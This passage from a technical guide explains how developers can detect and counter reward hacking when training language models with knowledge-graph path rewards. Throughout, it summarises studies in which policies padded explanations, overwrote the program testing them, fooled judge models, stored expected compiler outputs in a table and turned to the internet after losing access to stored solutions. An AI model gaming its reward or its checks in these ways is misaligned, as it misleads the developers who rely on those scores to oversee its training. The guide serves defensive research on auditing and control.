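Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Reviewing a sample of rewarded outputs shows what share were rewarded wrongly, and reviewing unrewarded ones shows how many correct answers the graph or the matcher misses. Calculating these rates separately for each relation or question type helps, because a policy may exploit only one of them.

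A clean result halfway through training doesn't rule out later exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite the program that tested them. The policies' first attempts failed and they went back to honest answers, but later attempts succeeded. A policy can't overwrite a read-only graph, but it may still find another exploit late in training.

### During training: behavioural signs

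Changes in behaviour are easier to track than quality, and tracking them can help reviewers decide which outputs to check. Within the first third of training in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the policies that learned to pad their explanations had begun citing more features than those in any other run. A check on length would have missed the padding, because the explanations became shorter. For a path-alignment reward, the equivalent measures would be the number of medical concepts per answer and the share of them that the answer uses.

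Another sign is a large group of outputs with exactly the same score. Zarov and colleagues looked for such groups in audits of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time, and usually found a fixed response that earned the score. Graph rewards often take only a few values, so many equal scores would be normal. A sudden rise in the frequency of one score would be more suspicious. Zarov and colleagues also reconstructed what the agents had built in the three best sessions of each environment.

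A policy that relies increasingly on a few relations may be exploiting a spurious path. A developer could record which relations appear in rewarded outputs and compare their shares with those at the start of training. If the share of birthplace questions answered through "worked at" rose from 10% to 60%, experts should review those answers. This proposed check would produce false alarms, because a policy that learns to use the correct relation also becomes more concentrated.

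Some damage leaves no such sign. In a repeat of the run that rewarded only the stated decision, quality ended 0.094 below the comparison run's, while the checker still gave almost every output full reward.

Language models can help search the outputs, but they are better at finding some exploits than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, an auditing agent flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited a biased judge. In another, with artificial examples from coding agents, comparing ten outputs at once raised a detector's F1 from 0.45 to 0.63. For exploits involving the meaning of the code, F1 was only 0 to 0.4. False medical reasoning in fluent prose could be similarly hard to detect.

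### After training: reviewing the reasoning

Expert review is the only method here that directly tests whether each step of the reasoning is true and supports the next. Reviewers can catch reversed relations, irrelevant concepts and correct conclusions reached by luck, but they cannot establish that the written reasoning led the model to its answer.

Reviewers also disagree. Raman and colleagues asked three people to rate the paths that a model had relied on most when answering questions correctly. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 1, paths from the real graph averaged 0.08 and 0.11 on the two question sets. The raters agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. *TripleGrader* (2026), a web tool for reviewing triples, lets reviewers record partial correctness, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Its agreement measure can then count scores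 of 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 2 and 9.

When ratings are this uncertain, comparisons are more informative than absolute scores. Reviewers should see, in random order, outputs from the model before and after training with the path reward, and from a copy trained only on the final answer. If the path reward improves reasoning, reviewers should prefer the outputs of the model trained with it to both of the others.

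Rephrasing the outputs is an easier way to test whether the policy has learned wording that the matcher scores highly. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on rewards from a model that scores reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased its responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. For a graph reward, a developer could replace labels such as "K excess" with ordinary medical terms and score the text again. The developer also has to rephrase and rescore outputs from before training, because a matcher that misses synonyms will lower their scores too.

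### After training: a second resource and withheld facts

A second knowledge base can expose errors in the first if its makers did not copy from the same sources. One test is to look up the entries that experts found wrong in the first and see whether the second has the same wrong values. If it does, the two are not independent. Suppose each knowledge base has the wrong birthplace for 5% of people. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only 0.25% of people, but if one copied from the other, they may both be wrong for 5%. Adding more checkers does not solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

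A developer can also withhold some facts from the reward and test the policy on them. Research on knowledge graph completion routinely hides facts for testing, but none of the studies of language models described above used withheld facts to look for exploitation. Kansal and Jha kept whole paths separate between training and test questions but deliberately allowed single triples to overlap, and most of their test questions share at least one with the training questions.

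For relations with one value, such as birthplaces, the developer removes a random 10% of the facts from the knowledge base, along with all training questions that depend on them. If accuracy then rose from 60% to 80% on the rewarded facts but only from 60% to 62% on the withheld ones, most of the gain would come from memorising entries. Memorising is useful if the entries are true, but it would not show that the policy had learned to reason.

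For relations that can have several values, such as prizes won, a developer can measure the harm from gaps in the graph by withholding known facts. The developer removes some confirmed prizes from the graph but keeps asking the policy about the people who won them. Under closed-world scoring, naming a withheld prize earns no reward. If the policy mentions these prizes less often after training than a copy trained with rewards from the full graph, the difference is due to the missing entries. Gaps that were already in the graph are harder to study because nobody has a list of them.

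Neither version detects errors that follow a pattern throughout the graph. If all the facts date from 2020, a policy that has learned to answer as if it were still 2020 will do well on the withheld facts too. Experts therefore need to check the withheld facts against current sources.

### A scrambled-path control

A path-alignment reward may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the path, such as extra training steps or longer answers. One way to check this is to train another copy of the model with a reward for naming entities from a scrambled path, keeping the answer reward and the rest of training the same. Kansal and Jha report no such control.

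The control should replace the entities on the real path with others that the model already mentions about as often, such as concepts linked to the wrong options. Random entities would make a poor control because the model would almost never name them, so the reward would rarely have any effect. Since the real path usually ends at the answer, a second version should keep both ends of the path and replace only the middle.

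| Entities that earn the path reward | Meaning if accuracy is as high as with the real path |
|---|---|
| All replaced | The gain does not depend on what the path contains |
| Both ends real, middle replaced | The gain does not depend on the intermediate steps |

If scrambling the path lowers accuracy, the path's content matters, but the model may still relate the entities incorrectly. A copy of the model rewarded only for the answer is also needed to show whether the real path helps or the scrambled one only does harm.

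Syed used a similar control for an agent that had to find a key and open a door. The agent's learning score was 0.39 without a graph and 0.69 with a correct graph that blocked irrelevant actions. Shuffling the graph's links while keeping their number the same reduced the score to 0.34. When the graph supplied bonuses instead of blocking actions, shuffling reduced the score from 0.65 to 0.45. In this task, the benefit came mainly from the graph's facts being correct.

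Results from mathematics show why the control is necessary. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers dispute the explanation, but anyone who had tested only the Qwen model with correct rewards could easily have credited the rewards with most of the gain.

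The control requires at least one more training run for each version, plus repeats to separate a real effect from chance. Syed used thirty runs per condition in a small simulated world, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. Three runs of each version on a small model would still be better than a single comparison, especially since two similar rewards in Kansal and Jha's experiments gave results 14 points apart.

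### What to do after finding exploitation

Repairing entries is the best-supported response when the flaw is in the stored data. Correcting labels was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments. Checking every entry may not be necessary, because errors are often concentrated. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of programming tests, repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the false rewards.

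The policy may keep its error after the developer corrects the graph. If every output in a group still gives Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace, all of them now earn 0, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The developer may need to return to an earlier checkpoint or teach the right answer by imitation before continuing with GRPO.

The natural fix for padding is to add a precision term to the reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the average number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4. With the exact reward, which also includes precision, it fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in one run and from 4.0 to 3.8 in the other, and true quality ended higher. But in a medical graph, a precision term could penalize relevant facts that are not on the stored path, so experts should check a sample of the penalized concepts before training continues.

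Sometimes the scoring rule itself has to change, for example by giving the path reward only when the answer is correct. *RANGER* (2026) trains an agent to search a graph and replaces the lookup of its final entity with a language model that judges whether the retrieved information logically supports the answer. Even with a small model as the judge, the results were at least as useful for later tasks as those from the lookup reward. This approach can give credit for valid reasoning that doesn't exactly match stored links, but the policy may learn to fool the judge.

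Stricter rules don't always reduce useful performance. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the grading programs in one set of tests for AI agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success. Those models had already finished training, so the result does not show what models would learn if trained under the stricter rules. Blocking one exploit can also lead a policy to another. In Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents turned to the internet after losing access to stored solutions.

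Stopping training early doesn't correct the reward, but it helps if the policy improves before it starts to exploit the reward. In the experiment with lists of train directions, the two checks rose together until about step 250. In a run where a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge of maths answers, the reward diverged from the independent estimate only near step 450. However, Arunkumar and colleagues' first padding policy ended with lower quality than it started with, so the developer would need to know whether any earlier checkpoint was better than the starting policy.

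### Can the policy exploit the independent check?

An independent check may have the same weaknesses as the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies learned to produce outputs that also got undeserved high scores from a separate judge, which the researchers had treated as ground truth. On a creative writing test, these outputs won 89.6% of comparisons.

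Zarov and colleagues found a similar failure in a task to build a compiler. To catch agents that had stored the expected outputs, the scoring program also ran copies of the test programs with the names and spacing changed. One agent built a table that ignored both. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. More thorough alterations made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but the researchers concluded that only newly generated programs would solve the problem completely. By the same logic, renaming the people in a knowledge graph would not catch every shortcut.

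Adding a check to the reward makes exploitation harder to detect, because training then favours outputs that satisfy both the check and the original reward. If the check stays outside the reward, the policy gets no feedback from it and cannot learn directly to pass it. Exploitative outputs may still pass if the check and the reward share a flaw. Experts, or a resource built from different sources, are less likely to share that flaw, so they are useful even for a small sample.

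Developers can also exploit a check without meaning to. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and experts review 200 outputs from each. By chance alone, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 85%. A developer who reports that score overstates the checkpoint's accuracy by about five points. The same happens when a developer tries many versions of the reward and keeps the one that does best on the check. The final measurement should use new questions that played no part in choosing the reward or the checkpoint.
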